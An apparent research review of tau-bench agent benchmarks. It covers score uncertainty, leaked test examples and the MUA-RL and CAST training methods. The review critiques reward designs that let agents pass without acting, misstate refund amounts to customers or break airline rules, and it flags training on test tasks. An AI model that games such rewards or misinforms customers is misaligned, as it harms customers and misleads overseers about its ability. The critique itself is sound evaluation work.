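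Final scores alone would not have revealed the leak, since a high score looks the same whether or not the agent has seen the answers. Even with the leaked examples, agents made expensive mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

### Which gaps mean anything?

Each HAL score comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so chance has a large effect. If an agent succeeds at a rate p on n tasks, attempted once each, the standard error is:

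√(p(1 − p) / n)

An 85% success rate on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 95%, which includes the scores of nearly every leading model.

The difference between two agents' scores reflects the uncertainty in both. The next table shows how many percentage points must separate two agents with success rates near 85% for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

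| Trials per task | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |

These thresholds are for judging which agent does better on these exact tasks. For other requests, it is safer to use the figures in the top row, however many trials the researchers ran.

By this measure, the English reruns show no clear difference among the leading airline agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B score within a point of one another, and Kimi-K3's seven-point deficit could also be due to chance. In retail, Qwen3.5-397B's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is probably real on these tasks. The lead is seven points on the 80 tasks that needed no repair or change for Japan.

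The top three telecom scores are too close to 100% to rank those models. Qwen3.5-397B failed about five of its 342 trials, and Qwen3.5-27B failed nine. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-point deficit is far too large to be chance, but it comes from tests with one simulated user and one set of reasoning settings.

The formula can also understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that trials are independent. Qwen3.5-27B's telecom score in Japanese had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across three runs, about three times what the formula predicts. The runs probably differed by more than chance variation in individual conversations, perhaps because of a technical fault.

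### How researchers train agents on these tasks

Training an agent requires tasks, customers to talk to, working tools and a way to recognise success. A tau-style environment supplies all of these without human labour.

Researchers use such tasks for training in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate recorded conversations, usually successful ones. In *reinforcement learning*, the model holds its own conversations, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely.

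Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, combine the two in MUA-RL. They started with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. They claim to be the first to put a simulated user inside reinforcement learning for tool-using agents. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate practice conversations.** The researchers produced about 2,000 conversations in nine settings. In five of these, language models played the agent, the customer and even the tools, using a small invented database. The other four used real software tools.
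2. **Imitate them.** After human annotators and another language model had removed bad conversations, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on the rest.
3. **Attempt the tasks.** The model then served customers in the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of the original tau-bench, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. It attempted each task eight times per round, with at most 30 turns per attempt.
4. **Grade the attempts.** A run earned a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.
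5. **Update the model.** Training raised the probability of what the agent had written in runs that did better than the task's average, and lowered it for the others.

The researchers repeated the last three steps for 25 rounds, which comes to roughly 33,000 conversations.

The last step uses a method called *group relative policy optimization*. It gives each of the eight runs an advantage, A_i, based on its reward, r_i:

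A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If two of the eight runs succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore changes the model most. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the task has no effect in that round.

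Training then maximises the average over the runs of:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of run i under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits ρ_i to a narrow range around 1, so that one batch of conversations can't change the model too much. The last term is a small penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. The calculation covers only the agent's words, because the model shouldn't learn to imitate the customer or the database.

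### What the training rewarded

MUA-RL grades agents less strictly during training than tau-bench does. Zhao and colleagues dropped the check that the agent tells the customer the required facts, because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore issue the right refund but tell the customer the wrong amount without losing reward.

The researchers argue that a reward based only on the outcome is hard to exploit, because an agent gains nothing just by formatting a tool call correctly. But in the original airline domain, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, and dropping the check on facts can only raise that figure. On Ethan Martin's task, an agent would earn the reward only by giving him the $150 certificate that the rules forbid, so any success would train the model to break that rule.

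During training, the agents also used the calculator and a tool for writing out their reasoning less often, and made fewer transfers to a human. Zhao and colleagues regard this as greater efficiency. It could be, but the final database doesn't show whether the agent used a calculator, so the training did not reward the habit itself.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested the models on tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user, and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use test that doesn't come from Sierra. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 32-billion-parameter model completed after different kinds of training.

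| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Generated conversations only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

The full procedure raised the retail score by 17 points and the airline score by 22. But the model trained on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in the original test sets, so it was apparently trained on the test tasks. The retail and airline tasks in tau2-bench are revised versions of those tasks. The gains show that the model learned its training tasks, but they are weak evidence that it would handle new requests better.

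Telecom is a fairer test, because the model hadn't trained on it. The model gained 3.5 points there, or about four tasks out of 114. The two smaller models gained 2.7 and 3.5 points. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all three models improved, so the training probably helped a little.

Training on the generated conversations lowered telecom scores by 5 to 10 points for all three model sizes. It raised the two larger models' scores in retail and airline, but the 8B model lost almost ten points in retail and gained a few in airline. Zhao and colleagues attribute the telecom drop to habits the models learned in the practice settings that don't suit customers who have their own tools. Reinforcement learning then more than reversed the drop.

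The pattern is reversed on the Berkeley test. Training on the generated conversations raised the 32B model's score by more than six points. Reinforcement learning alone did not raise it, but added 2.4 points when it followed the generated conversations. Training on conversations from nine varied settings apparently taught the model something general about using tools that repeated attempts at 165 retail and airline tasks did not.

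Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of a telecom task's final conditions that the agent satisfied, which gives credit for partial repairs. On this measure, the 14B model rose from 46.6% to 54.3%. They report a larger rise for the 32B model, from 23.7% to 45.1%, but the starting figure is below the model's ordinary success rate of 24.8%, which shouldn't be possible because every solved task counts as 100%.

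### Training with a critic

In CAST, Saeidi and colleagues tried to give the model more information than a pass or fail grade. If an agent handles ten steps well and then refunds the wrong purchase, a failing grade doesn't show which step was wrong.

Tau-bench provides 500 retail tasks for training, separate from its test tasks. Qwen3-32B attempted each one five times, with another Qwen model as the customer. A group of language models with access to the correct solutions then labelled every action in the 2,500 runs. An action counted as valid only if it contained no invented information, broke no rule and used the right tool.

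The researchers used the labels to train a *critic* that judges an action using only what the agent knows at that moment. The critic then reviewed an agent's actions before the software carried them out, and the researchers fine-tuned the final agent on the successful conversations.

The table shows pass^1 in percent for agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. "Plain fine-tuning" means training on successful runs without a critic. The telecom and telehealth tasks come from Tau-Trait, not from Sierra's benchmark.

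| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 4B, plain fine-tuning | 27.6 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| 4B, CAST | 26.1 | 19.0 | 26.4 | 33.8 |
| 4B, CAST with critic present | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1 | 13.5 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| 8B, plain fine-tuning | 27.6 | 14.0 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| 8B, CAST | 30.0 | 9.5 | 30.6 | 37.5 |
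| 8B, CAST with critic present | 29.8 | 20.5 | 38.9 | 32.5 |

CAST greatly improved both models in retail, but plain fine-tuning did almost as well. CAST's advantage is clearer in pass^4, where the 4B model scored 16.5% with CAST and 12.2% with plain fine-tuning, and the 8B model scored 14.8% and 12.2%. These differences amount to only three to five tasks.

The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points outside retail. In its table, however, without the critic the trained agents gain nothing on average across the other three domains, because small gains in telehealth offset losses in airline. Keeping the critic during the conversation helps in airline and telecom, but requires the company to run a second model. The telecom and telehealth sets are too small for these results to support firm conclusions.

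Before training, the 4B model may have passed many tasks because it rarely changed any records. It passed about seven retail tasks in all four trials, as many as an agent that does nothing, and its airline score of 32.5% was close to the do-nothing agent's 38%. Once it had learned to act, it could also make changes that the airline forbids, so the fall in its airline score to 19.0% may not reflect a loss of skill.

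The retail gains also depend on a low starting point. In Saeidi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 14.1% before training and 30.0% after training with CAST. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the same model scored 40.0% before any training. Some of CAST's gain may therefore come from teaching the model to work within one particular harness.

### General skill or fit to the test?

Both studies found large gains in the domains they trained on and small or mixed gains in others. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning particular stores, tools and rules. A company might want that, since its agent will work with one set of tools and one policy. But a training gain in tau-bench's retail domain doesn't show that the model would serve another business better.

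The Berkeley results are the best evidence of a more general gain. They also suggest that this gain depends more on varied practice than on repeated attempts at a few tasks. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, the full MUA-RL procedure raised the 32B model's score from 72.5% to 82.5%, but the test appears to have only about 50 tasks, judging by the gaps between scores.

Neither study shows that the agents learned to deal with real people. GPT-4o played the customer during MUA-RL's training, and GPT-4.1 played it in the tests. Both models come from the same company and probably share many habits, such as politeness, which an agent could learn to rely on after thousands of such conversations. Testing the trained agents with a simulated user from another developer would be an inexpensive check, and testing them in a few hundred conversations with people would be a better one.

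The leading models may also have seen tau-bench's tasks and answer keys in their training data, even if their developers never intended to train on them, because both have been public since 2024. The Japanese version partly tests this, since Yano and colleagues changed the names, airports and prices as well as the language. On tasks that needed no other changes, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well as in English or better, except that GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points lower on the airline tasks. If these models had memorised the wording of the English tasks, their scores should have fallen more.

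The check is only partial because many order, item and reservation numbers stayed the same, and a model could have memorised them. Renumbering the records and rerunning the English tasks would test for memorisation directly. The results for trained agents don't include how often the agents break procedural rules before and after training. This matters because training with a reward based on the final database can raise the score while making agents break those rules more often.
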